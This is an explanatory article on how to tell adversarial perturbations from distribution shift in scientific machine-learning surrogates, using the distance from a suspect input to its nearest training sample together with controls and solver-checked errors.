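# Telling adversarial perturbations from distribution shift in scientific machine learning by distance to the nearest training sample

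## What is the difference between an adversarial perturbation and distribution shift?

In scientific machine learning, an adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input that a person or an optimisation program chooses in order to make the model's output wrong. Distribution shift is a difference between the process that generates a model's inputs in use and the process that generated its training inputs. Either can ruin a prediction, and an engineer who sees only a strange input and a bad answer may not know which one occurred. The remedy for tampering is to secure the sensors or the data link, whereas a legitimate but unfamiliar case requires more training data or a run of the slow simulation that the model replaces. One approach is to find the nearest reference sample, meaning the sample from the training distribution that lies closest to the suspect input, and examine how the two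 differ.

### Surrogate models, neural operators and inference networks

A surrogate model is a trained network that replaces a slower numerical simulation, called the solver. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) studies surrogates of a heat exchanger, a channel in which a fluid picks up heat from the walls. The input is 102 numbers, which give the fluid's speed and temperature at the inlet and the heating of the wall at 100 points along its length. The output is the pressure and velocity of the fluid at 3,977 points. A trained network can compute this in milliseconds, while a detailed simulation can take hours. The four networks in the study had average errors of 1.3 to 1.5 per cent on test data.

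Those four networks are neural operators, which map one function to another. A simpler example is heat in a metal rod. The input is the starting temperature as a function of position along the rod, and the output is the temperature at every position and every later time. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) train networks on this problem in *StablePDENet*, giving them the starting temperature at 101 points.

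An inference network works in the opposite direction from a surrogate, estimating physical parameters or classes from measured or simulated data. One familiar kind estimates a star's surface temperature from its spectrum. Its answers are harder to check than a surrogate's because nobody has an independent record of the true temperature of most real stars, while a surrogate's developers can usually run the solver again.

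### How someone chose an input, and where inputs come from

The terms come from research on image classifiers. In the classic demonstration, an attacker slightly alters the pixels of a photograph that a classifier labels correctly, and the classifier changes its label although a person still sees the same picture. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example more broadly, as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. This definition depends on who supplied the input and why, and does not require the input itself to have any special property. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) adds that the attack need not succeed, because if only successful attempts counted, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100 per cent by definition.

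Studies of scientific models usually define an adversarial perturbation more narrowly, as a limited change δ to a known input x, called the parent input. The model then receives x+δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest allowed size of the change, so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The effect of a given budget depends on how size is measured. Roy and colleagues count altered entries and allow between 1 and 10 of the 102 to change. For the rod, Huang and colleagues limit the change at each point separately. A limit of 0.05 at each of 101 points allows a total Euclidean (straight-line) length of up to 0.05 × √101, about 0.50, so a change that looks negligible on a plot can be sizeable when measured as a distance.

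The training distribution is the process that generated the training inputs, not the finite set of stored samples. For a surrogate model, this process is often a short piece of code whose settings the developers know, which is not the case for photographs. In the heat exchanger benchmark, the inlet speed lies between 4.0 and 5.0 metres per second, the inlet temperature lies between 263 and 323 kelvin, and the wall heating follows half a sine wave. If a plant later runs at 6 metres per second, the surrogate faces distribution shift without any attack.

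An input can be rare without being shifted, because an outlier can come from a low-density part of the training distribution, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out. Training samples also leave gaps because the input space has a high dimension and a training set may be unable to cover it (*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). A model may therefore fail on an input with no training sample nearby, even though that input could have come from the training distribution.

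An input is adversarial if someone chose it to make the model fail, and shifted if it comes from outside the training distribution. It can be both, either or neither. Suppose an attacker changes the reported inlet speed of the heat exchanger from 4.3 to 4.6 metres per second because the surrogate does badly there. The input is adversarial but not shifted, because the training data covered that speed. Suppose the attacker instead raises the heating at one of the 100 wall points. Every reading may be within its permitted range, but the profile now has a spike that no half sine wave has, so the input is both adversarial and shifted. A heater with a burnt-out section also produces a profile unlike those in training, but no attacker chose it, so it is only shifted. The readings on an ordinary day are neither.

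This independence holds for single inputs but weakens across many, because an attack program that runs on many parent inputs generates a distribution of its own. In the 2026 version of *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, Sun writes the attack as a map T(x) = x + δ(x), which carries the original input distribution to a new one with more probability where the model does badly. Gilmer and colleagues had already pointed out that a defender can detect a fixed attack procedure statistically, but that an attacker who adapts to the defender's model leaves no fixed distribution to look for. This overlap between attacks and distribution shift probably explains some of the field's loose use of terms. For instance, *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) groups the detection of adversarial inputs with that of other shifts under one broad meaning of "out-of-distribution".

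### Manipulated, unfamiliar or wrong

People often conflate three questions about a suspect input: whether someone manipulated it, whether it lies outside what the training data covered, and whether the model's answer is wrong. Each question needs a different kind of evidence.

Whether an input was manipulated depends on how it was produced. In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026) attack a fluid-flow surrogate with a smooth bump spread over roughly 20 of 64 grid points. They chose this shape because noise in a cluster of sensors, or calibration drift, could look similar. If a drifting sensor produced exactly the bump that the attack found, the two inputs would be the same 64 numbers, and no calculation on those numbers alone, including any distance to a training sample, could tell them apart. An investigator would need the sensor logs or the parent input. A distance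 can still make one explanation more likely than the other if attacks and sensor faults tend to produce different distances.

Checking coverage means comparing the input with the training distribution, and it is easy to measure something else by mistake. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. They scored each picture by how far its features, the numbers the network computes just before choosing a label, lay from those of the training pictures. The score separated dogs from familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network had never needed features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the dogs' features lay close to those of cats. This figure describes the internal features of one classifier and does not carry over to distances between physical inputs, but for those distances too, being far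 from the training data under a chosen measure is not the same as coming from another distribution.

Whether the answer is wrong depends on the model as well as the input. Huang and colleagues trained three networks on smooth starting temperatures for the rod, then tested them on a curve with a sudden jump, which the training data did not contain. Their own network came closer to the solver's solution than the other two did, although the input was equally unfamiliar to all three. In the same paper, a standard network for the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady vibration, had an average error of 33 per cent on unaltered test inputs in one setting, and an attack with a budget of 0.05 raised that only to 35 per cent. A perfect detector of manipulation would have correctly passed those unaltered inputs, and the user would still have received bad answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning*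 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology, excludes from the term inaccuracy that arises from design flaws without any adversary.

### Why altering a physical input alters the correct answer

A photograph of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a photograph of a cat. The attacker can therefore hold the correct label fixed and count any change of output as an error. A physical model offers no such shortcut. If the wall of the heat exchanger really is hotter, the fluid really does flow differently, and a good surrogate ought to change its output. With f for the model and S for the solver, one has to keep three differences apart:

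- f(x+δ) − f(x), the change in the model's output;
- S(x+δ) − S(x), the change in the correct output;
- f(x+δ) − S(x+δ), the solver-checked error, which compares model and solver at the same altered input.

Suppose the output is a single number, and the model and solver both give 1.00 at the parent input x. At x+δ, the model gives 1.30 and the solver gives 1.05. The model's output has changed by 0.30, but 0.05 of that change is correct, so the solver-checked error is 0.25. Comparing the new prediction with the old solver answer, S(x), would give an error of 0.30 because it would count the correct change as error. The error would have been zero if the solver had also moved to 1.30. If the model had stayed at 1.00 while the solver moved to 1.25, the error would have been 0.25 even though the model's output had not changed.

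An identity in the work of Huang and colleagues ties the quantities together. Write e(x) = f(x) − S(x) for the model's error at x. Then

f(x+δ) − f(x) = [S(x+δ) − S(x)] + [e(x+δ) − e(x)].

In the example, 0.30 = 0.05 + (0.25 − 0), where the bracketed term is the error the attack caused. If the model had already been 0.10 too high at the parent input, so that its output moved from 1.10 to 1.30, the solver-checked error would still be 0.25, but the attack would have caused only 0.15 of it. Sun points out that a perfect surrogate's output can also change a lot, even though its solver-checked error is zero everywhere, so a large change in output is not by itself evidence of a defect.

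For real surrogates the output is a whole curve or field, so comparing only the sizes of two changes can miss a difference in shape. Huang and colleagues therefore measured the change in the correct solution, the change in the network's output, and the mismatch between them, each divided by the size of the input change. For the rod, at a budget of 0.05, the correct solution changed by 0.11 and a standard network's output by 9.64, with a mismatch of 9.63, so nearly all of the network's change was error. On the Helmholtz equation, the correct solution changed by 0.0143 and the network's output by 0.0140, but the mismatch was 0.0035, about a quarter of the true response, because the output changed by about the right amount but partly in the wrong shape.

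Researchers disagree about how far the correct answer moves under a small change in the input. Roy, Chakraborty and Alam assume it stays close to the original, because the solution of a well-posed equation depends continuously on its inputs. But continuity guarantees only that the movement shrinks to zero as δ does, and does not limit the ratio between them. Huang and colleagues show that this ratio grows without limit for the Helmholtz equation near resonance. The largest response per unit of input change is 1/(6πη + η²), where η is the distance from the resonant setting. This comes to 0.03 at η = 0.5π and 0.53 at η = 0.1, and the same formula gives about 5.3 at η = 0.01. Under the perturbations they tried on their four equations, the correct solution never moved by more than about a third of the input change, which supports Roy, Chakraborty and Alam's assumption for everyday benchmarks.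 The assumption would fail near a resonance, but recomputing the solver's answer at x+δ is safe in both cases.

Adesoji and Chen (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness for Fourier Neural Operators*, presented what they described as the first study of adversarial robustness in scientific discovery models. A Fourier neural operator performs part of its calculation on the frequencies that make up the input function. Adesoji and Chen attacked such models on three fluid-flow problems, trying to maximise the squared difference between model and solver at the altered input, which is in effect the solver-checked error. They did this directly only for the Navier–Stokes equations. The models for Burgers' equation and Darcy flow used coarsened inputs that the solver could not accept, so they replaced S(x+δ) with the solver's answer for the nearest of several thousand randomly generated inputs.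 They call that substitute input the "closest surrogate", a usage unrelated to surrogate models.

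## How is the closest training-distribution sample found and compared?

Adesoji and Chen used a "closest surrogate" search to find substitutes for attacked inputs that their solver could not accept. Their networks used only every eighth value on the solver's grid, so they drew new random fields on the full grid, coarsened each one the same way, and picked the field with the smallest L2 (Euclidean) distance from the altered input. They drew 5,000 fields for Burgers' equation, a simple model of a moving fluid, and 10,000 for Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material.

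The match could be poor. Adesoji and Chen note that an altered Burgers input can differ greatly from its closest surrogate, and that 10,000 fields may be too few to match the altered Darcy inputs even by eye. They print no distances and do not run the search on unaltered inputs for comparison. It is therefore unclear whether the attack caused the mismatch or whether any input would have been just as far from its nearest field. A poor match also distorts the error they measured. With r* for the chosen field,

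f(x+δ) − S(r*) = [f(x+δ) − S(x+δ)] + [S(x+δ) − S(r*)],

and only the first bracket is the solver-checked error. On the Navier–Stokes equations, where they ran the solver directly, the error grew less steeply with the budget, and they list the use of the exact solver as one possible reason.

Sun later repeated the lookup with stored sets of 200, 2,000 and 20,000 inputs to test how strong an attack it can support. On Burgers' equation with a budget of 0.5, the attacks reached mean squared errors of 1.14, 1.21 and 1.24, measured against the solver in units of 10⁻⁴. An attack that used both the solver's output and its derivative reached 2.73. An attack that used the exact solver output without the derivative reached only 0.92, so poor matching probably wasn't what limited the lookup attacks.

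Both studies used the nearest sample as a source of answers. To use it to test a suspect input, an investigator also has to choose a suitable distance measure and find out how large the distance is for ordinary inputs. The procedure below combines standard methods that researchers developed for different purposes.

### The procedure

The suspect input is q, the reference samples are r₁, …, r_N, and the held-out inputs are h₁, …, h_m. Held-out inputs are unaltered inputs from the training distribution that the developers kept out of both the reference set and the model's training.

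1. Normalise q, the reference samples and the held-out inputs with the same constants.
2. Choose a distance D, preferably before looking at q.
3. Find the nearest reference sample r* and record the nearest-sample distance, d(q) = min_j D(q, r_j).
4. Inspect the difference field q − r*, which is the difference between the two inputs at every point.
5. Compute d(h_i) for every held-out input in the same way, and rank d(q) among the results.

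The rank gives a p-value:

p(q) = (1 + number of held-out inputs with d(h_i) ≥ d(q)) / (m + 1).

Suppose there are 999 held-out inputs, and 4 of them are at least as far from their nearest reference sample as q is from its own. Then p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. If q came from the same process as the held-out inputs, its distance would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of distances, and a p-value this small would occur about five times in a thousand. With only 99 held-out inputs, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01. A small p-value is evidence that q is unlike the held-out inputs, but it does not establish that someone attacked q.

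*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used a formula of this form to detect altered photographs. It ranked the input's probability, rather than a distance, against the probabilities of the training images. The probabilities came from a generative model, a network trained to imitate the distribution of the images. Ranking a nearest-sample distance against the training samples would fail because every stored sample is at distance zero from itself. Leaving each sample out of its own search removes the zeros, but fresh held-out inputs are safer if the developers also used the training samples to tune the distance. Song and colleagues also checked that the p-values of unaltered test images were almost evenly spread between 0 and 1, a check that any such ranking needs.

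Normalisation matters because the distance combines quantities with different units. In the heat exchanger benchmark of Roy and colleagues, the inlet temperature spans 60 kelvin and the inlet speed spans 1 metre per second. Without normalisation, a temperature difference of 1 kelvin would count as much as the entire range of speeds. Dividing each quantity by its spread in the training data fixes this. The 100 wall-heating values together would still outweigh the two inlet values, so an investigator may want to weight the groups separately.

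The rescaling constants should come from the training data and stay fixed. *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics* (2026) instead rescales each variable in every simulation by that simulation's own statistics. The paper describes this as common practice, with possible drawbacks for systems of several fields. In a nearest-sample search, it would hide some alterations completely. For example, if an attacker doubled every value in a field, the rescaling would undo the doubling and leave the distance unchanged.

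If q = x + δ, the difference field in step 4 is q − r* = (x − r*) + δ, which is the ordinary gap between the parent input and its neighbour plus the attacker's change. An investigator without the parent input cannot separate the two exactly, but they may look different. Isolated spikes are easier to see when the field is plotted over space, while fine ripples are easier to see in a plot of its Fourier coefficients, which measure how much of each wavelength the field contains, especially after dividing each coefficient by its usual spread. Ripples are worth looking for because Sun found that the attacks that used the solver's derivative produced visibly finer patterns than the others on Burgers' equation and the Navier–Stokes equations.

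### Where the reference samples come from

The simplest method is to search the stored training inputs. This always finds the nearest stored input, the solver's answer for it is usually already saved, and the search is fast. In Sun's timings for batches of 50 Burgers inputs, an attack step took 0.0095 seconds when it looked up the nearest of 20,000 stored inputs and 0.167 seconds when it ran the solver. The method is weaker for inputs that fall in the gaps between stored samples.

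A stored training set can also lack variants that were generated during training. Horowitz and Melchior (2022), in *Plausible Adversarial Attacks on Direct Parameter Inference Models in Astrophysics*, trained an inference network on simulated dark matter maps that they randomly rotated and shifted as training ran. A shifted copy of a map belongs to that training distribution but may differ from the stored original at almost every point, so the search would also have to try rotations and shifts of the stored maps.

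Developers who know the generator can draw new samples from it. *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics* defines in-distribution test cases as those whose starting conditions come from the same random generator as the training data. For surrogate models, the generator is often a Gaussian random field, whose values at any set of grid points follow a joint normal distribution. In Sun's method for sampling such a field, one chooses a variance for each spatial frequency, draws an independent normal number for each, multiplies it by the square root of the variance, and turns the resulting coefficients into a field with an inverse Fourier transform.

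New draws must go through the same processing as the training inputs. Sun rescales each Burgers input to run from 0 to 1 and converts each Darcy field into a map with only two values, 3 and 12. Searching the unprocessed fields would compare q with the wrong distribution.

The time needed to draw a new input depends on the kind of model. For a surrogate model, the input is a random field, which takes almost no time to draw because the search does not need the solver's output. For an inference network, the input is the output of a simulation, so each draw requires choosing physical parameters from the simulator's prior, the distribution that the developers assigned to them, and running the simulator. Horowitz and Melchior had 10,000 simulations in total, which they describe as very coarse by the standards of cosmology.

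Random sampling also fills gaps slowly when an input can vary independently in many directions. Once the distance to the nearest sample is small, it shrinks roughly as N^(−1/n) for N samples in n dimensions. Halving it in 32 dimensions takes about 2³² (four billion) times as many samples.

An optimiser can search in a more directed way. A generative model G turns a list of random numbers z into a sample, so one can adjust z until the sample is as close to q as possible:

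z* = argmin_z ‖G(z) − q‖, r* = G(z*).

*A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks* (2024) has nearly the same formula, with a class label as an extra input to G, but uses it to construct attacks on image classifiers.

The accuracy of the result depends on both G and the optimiser. If G never learned to produce some legitimate kind of input, inputs of that kind will look far from the training distribution. If G can produce unphysical samples, an altered input may look close to the training distribution. The optimiser may also stop at a local optimum instead of the closest sample, so it should be run from several starting values of z.

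A more basic problem arises if G can produce any field. A Gaussian random field with variance at every frequency gives every possible field some probability density, so a search over all its coefficients would return q itself, at distance zero, however improbable those coefficients were. The search has to penalise improbable values of z, for example by minimising ‖G(z) − q‖² + λ‖z‖², and the distance then depends on λ. Song and colleagues instead looked for the most probable image within a fixed maximum change of the input. An exact solution was computationally intractable, so they adjusted the pixels one at a time. Their method returns a cleaned-up image but cannot measure how far the input was from the distribution, because the user sets the allowed change in advance.

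When the generator has only a few settings, no learned model is needed. Suppose the wall heating in the heat exchanger always follows half a sine wave and only the height of the wave varies. Fitting the height to the 100 reported values by least squares gives the nearest possible profile. If an attacker adds a spike to one reading in the middle of the wall, the fitted wave rises there by about 2 per cent of the spike. The other 98 per cent is easy to see in the difference field.

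Ranking q's distance against those of held-out inputs compensates for some of these defects, because a sparse reference set or a poor generative model increases the distances of ordinary inputs too. This works only if the held-out inputs go through the same search as q, with the same reference set, penalty and starting points.

### Choosing the distance

The relative L2 distance divides the length of the difference by the length of a typical input, so a value of 0.1 means the difference is 10 per cent of that length. The maximum distance is the largest difference at any single point. Suppose r* differs from an unaltered input by 0.05 at each of 100 points. The L2 distance before division is 0.50 and the maximum distance is 0.05. If an attacker increases the difference at one point to 0.30, the L2 distance rises only to 0.58, while the maximum distance rises sixfold. The maximum distance therefore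 suits isolated spikes, but a change elsewhere affects it only if the difference there exceeds the current maximum.

On a field with only two values, the L2 distance depends only on how many cells differ. For Sun's Darcy inputs, it equals 9√n when n cells differ. One of Sun's attacks could flip up to 437 cells. The distance would be the same whether those cells were scattered across the map or formed a strip where the boundary between two materials had moved, but only the strip resembles ordinary variation between training inputs.

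The whitened distance takes ordinary variation into account by dividing each direction by the spread of the training data in that direction. For independent Fourier coefficients with standard deviations σ_k,

D_w(q, r)² = Σ_k (q_k − r_k)² / σ_k².

When the quantities are correlated, the Mahalanobis distance applies the same idea using their full covariance matrix. The spreads can be hard to estimate. For example, 200 stored inputs with 1,024 values each can vary in at most 199 directions, so the estimated spread in every other direction is zero, and dividing by it fails.

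Even when the spread in a direction is known, it can be too small to divide by. In one common type of smooth random field, with correlation length ℓ, the standard deviation at angular frequency ω is proportional to exp(−ℓ²ω²/4). At ℓω = 10 this is about 10⁻¹¹ of its largest value, far below the rounding error of 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the whitened distance would mostly measure rounding error. Setting a minimum spread avoids this problem but gives less weight to real alterations in the directions where the minimum applies.

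A derivative-sensitive distance compares the slopes of two fields, either alone or together with their values. Taking a derivative multiplies the Fourier coefficient at frequency k by k, up to a constant, so this distance gives more weight to fine ripples. It does not require an estimate of the training data's spread.

### A change in one Fourier coefficient

An example shows how much the choice of distance measure matters. Suppose an input consists of 32 independent, normally distributed Fourier coefficients with mean zero and standard deviation σ_k = 1/k². Its typical norm is the square root of Σ 1/k⁴, or about 1.04. If an attacker adds 0.02 to coefficient 20, the change is about 1.9 per cent of the typical norm but 8 times that coefficient's standard deviation of 1/400 = 0.0025.

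Suppose the nearest sample is 0.200 from the unaltered input in L2 distance and has the same value for coefficient 20. Changing that coefficient of the input by 0.02 increases the distance to √(0.200² + 0.02²) = 0.201. This 0.5% increase would be too small to distinguish from the differences between held-out inputs.

The attacker's change affects the whitened distance very differently. Two independent samples differ in coefficient k with variance 2σ_k², so each of the 32 coefficients adds 2 on average to the squared distance. The squared distance therefore has a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of 16. The attacker's change adds 8² = 64, which raises the mean to 128, four standard deviations higher. The table gives the same calculation for three distances.

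| Distance | Expected squared distance between two independent samples | Amount the change adds | Amount added, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 2.16 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| First derivative | 3.23 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Whitened | 64 | 64 | 4 |

Comparing first derivatives helps only a little, because random differences in the first few coefficients still dominate the distance between two samples, even though the change is 31 per cent of the typical norm of the slope. Taking second derivatives would multiply coefficient k by k², which exactly cancels the spread of 1/k², so the distance between second derivatives is the whitened distance in this example, but would differ from it with another spectrum.

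The figures in the table are for typical pairs, and the nearest of many samples is closer than a typical one. For a typical input and 5,000 random draws, an approximate calculation gives a smallest squared whitened distance of about 25 before the change and about 64 after it, even allowing for the nearest sample to be a different one after the change. The squared distances for held-out inputs would vary by about 5 around 25, so the altered input would be farther from its nearest sample than nearly all of them. Doubling the number of draws would reduce the nearest-sample distance by only about 3 per cent.

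The attack stands out because it changes a coefficient that hardly varies in training. Adding the same 0.02 to coefficient 1, whose standard deviation is 1, would add 0.0004 to the expected 64. The example also assumes that the investigator knows the distribution perfectly, which makes the search unnecessary because the input's squared whitened length is enough to reveal the attack. This squared length has a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 8, and the change to coefficient 20 adds 64 on average, or eight standard deviations. Searching for the nearest sample is more useful when the training inputs form several clusters or a curved surface, which a single centre and set of spreads describe badly.

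### Learned features and summary statistics

An investigator can compare the features a network computes from its inputs rather than the raw inputs. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, did this for attacked photographs. For each photograph, they estimated which training images had helped the classifier most by calculating how giving each training image slightly more weight would change the classifier's error on that photograph. They then measured how close those images were to the photograph in feature space. The most helpful images tended to be among the nearest neighbours of ordinary photographs, but this link was much weaker for attacked ones.

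Cohen and colleagues' detector learns from examples of both ordinary and attacked photographs, and it has to go through the whole training set for every new photograph. A ranking against held-out inputs, by contrast, needs no attacked examples in advance. Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier detector, by Lee and colleagues, that measured the Mahalanobis distance from a photograph's features to the nearest class average. Lee and colleagues reported that this worked significantly better than Euclidean distance.

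*Active Learning with Selective Time-Step Acquisition for PDEs* (2025) reports a related comparison between generated and true simulation states. A surrogate model trained on very little data generated sequences of states that were visibly wrong. The researchers then plotted a Fourier neural operator's internal features for individual states, along the main directions in which the features of true states vary. Only a few of the generated states lay far from the true ones. Comparing individual states can therefore miss errors in how they follow one another, so an investigator has to decide whether to treat a single state or a whole sequence as one sample.

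If an alteration changes the solver's answer but not the network's features, the prediction becomes wrong while the feature distance stays the same. Distances between raw inputs do not have this problem. For classifiers, an experiment by Li and colleagues with dogs and cats showed that quite different inputs can have similar features.

Point-by-point comparison does not work for some measurements. Two simulations of the universe with the same physical parameters but different random starting conditions have clumps of matter in different places, so even the nearest simulated map may be a poor match. Astronomers usually compare such maps using a summary statistic, the power spectrum, which gives the amount of variation at each spatial scale. Horowitz and Melchior altered maps in a way that moved their network's parameter estimates by about two standard deviations while changing the power spectrum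 by less than 0.1 per cent, well below the natural variation between maps. A nearest-simulation search based on power spectra would not have identified the altered maps as unusual.

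## What does a large difference say about an attack?

Suppose an attack makes a surrogate model fail, and the altered input is far from every reference sample. This could mean that the input is artificial, in that the process behind the training data would practically never produce it. It could also mean that the network was extrapolating and would have failed on legitimate inputs at that distance too, in which case the attack provides little evidence about fragility near familiar data. A filter in front of the model can deal with artificial inputs, whereas poor extrapolation calls for more training data or a narrower operating range.

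### The case for each reading

The artificial-input reading relies on the fact that physical inputs often vary in far fewer ways than they have grid values. Huang and colleagues trained networks on the Poisson equation, which gives, for example, the steady temperature in a rod with a heat source. Their sources were cubic polynomials sampled at 100 points. A cubic has only four coefficients, so an attack that adjusts the 100 values separately can change the source in 96 independent directions in which the training sources never varied. The network therefore had no training data on how to respond to changes in those directions.

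Experiments on images suggest that attacks do leave the data in this way. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a generator that draws letters from 1,000 fonts and randomly shifts, rotates and stretches them. For each attacked letter, they searched for the closest letter the generator could produce in the same font. The search almost always returned the original letter, so the distance between the attacked letter and the closest one was about the length of the attacker's change. This means the change was nearly perpendicular to the set of possible letters.

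A network's developers know its average error on test inputs, but they know much less about its error far from the training samples. If errors generally grow with distance from those samples, an attack that ends far away may only have found a region where the network extrapolates badly. An engineer who uses the network only within its tested range could then reasonably give the attack little weight.

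These interpretations overlap, because an artificial input also forces the network to extrapolate. They differ on whether the network would also fail on legitimate inputs at a similar distance.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested a classifier that decides whether a drawn curve crosses itself. They knew exactly how the drawings were generated, and a program recomputed the correct label whenever the generator's settings changed, much as a solver would for a surrogate model. Attacks that could alter any pixel cut the classifier's accuracy from 98.75 to 12.86 per cent. Attacks that could alter only the generator's settings, and so always produced a possible drawing, left it at 94.8 per cent even at the most damaging of nine sizes. The remaining errors tended to involve curves close to the true boundary between the two classes, which people also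 find hard to classify.

Unfamiliar drawings did not cause failures on that scale. Classifiers trained on drawings from either of two generators scored above 97.5 per cent on drawings from the other. This counts against the extrapolation reading, at least for that kind of unfamiliarity. But when Kindermans and Staats added random pixel noise to the training drawings, adversarial errors fell about as much as when they restricted the attack. The training data's lack of coverage was therefore part of the problem, although the missing inputs were noisy drawings that the generator would never have produced.

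Huang and colleagues' results for surrogate models fit the same pattern, although they did not design their study to test it. On the Poisson equation, an attack that could alter each value separately, with a budget of 0.05, raised a standard network's error from 6.6 to 791 per cent of the size of the correct solution. On the heated rod, the same kind of attack raised the error from 1.2 to 54 per cent. On the Helmholtz equation, the attack barely raised the error. It could change only the ten sine coefficients that also varied in training, and only by 5 per cent of their combined length. For a typical input, that is less than half a standard deviation of even the least variable coefficient, so the altered inputs remained plausible draws. The comparison is loose because the equations and the measures of budget differ, and the Helmholtz network was inaccurate even before the attack.

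However, an attack does not have to produce an implausible input. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), attacks that stayed on an approximation of the data manifold, the surface on which ordinary images lie, succeeded more often than attacks that left it. The approximations came from a generative model or from the main directions of variation in the training images, so some of these attacks may have left the true surface. But Stutz and colleagues also found successful attacks among the images their letter generator could produce, where the surface was known. These attacks were harder to find than ordinary ones, and Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary generalisation errors.

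Neither reading establishes intent. An engineer might use a surrogate to search for the wall heating that gives the lowest predicted pressure drop. If the surrogate wrongly predicts a very low pressure drop for some odd heating profile, the search will tend to end there. The resulting input could be as artificial as an attacker's, and the prediction as wrong, even though nobody wanted the model to fail.

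### How much of the difference the attack supplied

A large difference may have little to do with the attack. With n for the nearest reference sample (r* above), it is the sum of the attacker's change δ and the existing gap x − n, so the squared distance is

‖x + δ − n‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖x − n‖² + 2δ·(x − n).

The last term is zero if the change is perpendicular to the gap. In many dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular, so zero is a reasonable default. With a change of 0.02 and an existing gap of 0.20, the squared distance is 0.0004 + 0.0400 = 0.0404, and the attack contributes about 1 per cent of it. The distance would grow to 0.22 if the change pointed directly away from n, and shrink to 0.18 if it pointed directly towards n. In the second case, the attacked input would be closer to the training data than its parent is.

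The nearest reference sample may be a different one after the attack, but the triangle inequality still limits how much the distance can change:

d(x) ≥ d(x + δ) − ‖δ‖.

Suppose an investigator measures a distance of 0.201 and knows that the budget was 0.02. Even without the parent input, the investigator can conclude that it was at least 0.181 from every reference sample. When the distance is many times the budget, most of it reflects the parent input and the sparseness of the reference set, so it is weak evidence that the attack produced something artificial.

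This argument holds only if the budget and the distance are measured the same way. On the heated rod, for example, a perturbation within the limit of 0.05 per point could produce an L2 distance ten times as large as that limit. Using the whitened distance can also reverse the conclusion, as in the earlier example with 32 Fourier coefficients.

The choice of reference samples matters as much. Stutz and colleagues searched the outputs of a generator that could reproduce the original letter, so the letter had almost no distance to its nearest reference before the attack, and nearly all of the measured distance came from the attack. If they had searched a sparse set of stored letters, the same attack would have started from a letter already some distance from its nearest reference, and that distance might have been much larger than the one the attack added.

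### Combining distance with error

The distance is more useful alongside the solver-checked error, which compares the model's output with the solver's at the same altered input. An input can count as "far" if few held-out inputs are as far from their nearest reference samples, and its error can count as "large" if few held-out inputs have an error that large.

| Distance | Solver-checked error | What the case supports | What remains open |
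|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Small | The model works at this input. | Someone may have altered the input without harming the prediction. |
| Near | Large | The model has a weakness close to familiar data. | The parent input may have had the same error before any attack. |
| Far | Small | The model extrapolated correctly here. | The input may misreport the real system. |
| Far | Large | The model failed on an unfamiliar input. | The cause may be the distance itself or the particular change that the attacker chose. |

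A large error on an input close to a training sample is the clearest evidence that a model is fragile, because unfamiliar data cannot explain the error. It does not prove an attack, since a legitimate input could trigger the same weakness.

An input far from the training data can do damage even when the surrogate's solver-checked error is small. Suppose a heat exchanger's inlet is at 300 kelvin and an attacker changes the reported value to 330, above the training range. If the surrogate and the solver predict the same flow at 330 kelvin, the solver-checked error is zero, but the prediction is wrong for the real plant because the fluid is still at 300. Comparing the surrogate with the solver can reveal faults in the surrogate, but an engineer needs a second sensor or some other independent measurement to detect a false input.

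When the input is far and the error is large, both readings remain possible, and choosing between them takes further comparisons.

### Controls

The simplest control is the parent input. Its distance to the nearest training sample and the model's error on it show how much of the gap and the failure existed before the attack. Someone who runs an attack as a test has the parent input, but someone investigating a real incident may not.

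Another control is to add random changes of the same size to the same parent. These should obey the same limits as the attack, so if the attack could alter only three readings, each random change should also alter three. A random change usually leaves the input about as far from its nearest reference sample as the attack did, because both changes are small compared with the parent's distance from its nearest reference sample, so the main difference is their direction. If the attack does far more damage than the random changes, the damage depends on the direction the attacker chose. Roy and colleagues found this when they ran the control on the heat exchanger.

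Random changes aren't always harmless. *Robust DNN Surrogate Models with Uncertainty Quantification via Adversarial Training* (2022) compared how much a surrogate's output and a simulator's output changed when the input changed slightly. For both random and adversarial changes, the conventionally trained surrogate's range of responses barely overlapped the simulator's. A surrogate like that has a general problem with small changes, and an attack on it may only find a bad case faster than ordinary noise would.

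A fair comparison also has to account for the number of inputs tried. An attack program may try thousands and keep the worst, so its result will look worse than the average of a few random changes even if its optimisation adds nothing. Comparing its result with the worst of the same number of random changes shows what the optimisation added. The average over random changes is still the better guide to the effect of sensor noise.

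The most direct test of the extrapolation reading is to compare the error on the attacked input with the errors on legitimate inputs about as far from their nearest training samples. Developers can take these inputs from the held-out set. If the errors are similar, the failure is ordinary extrapolation. The set may contain no such inputs, especially with a whitened distance, which can put an attacked input farther out than any held-out one. Developers then can't make the comparison, but the lack of a match is itself evidence for the artificial-input reading.

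All of these comparisons need a separate solver answer for each input.

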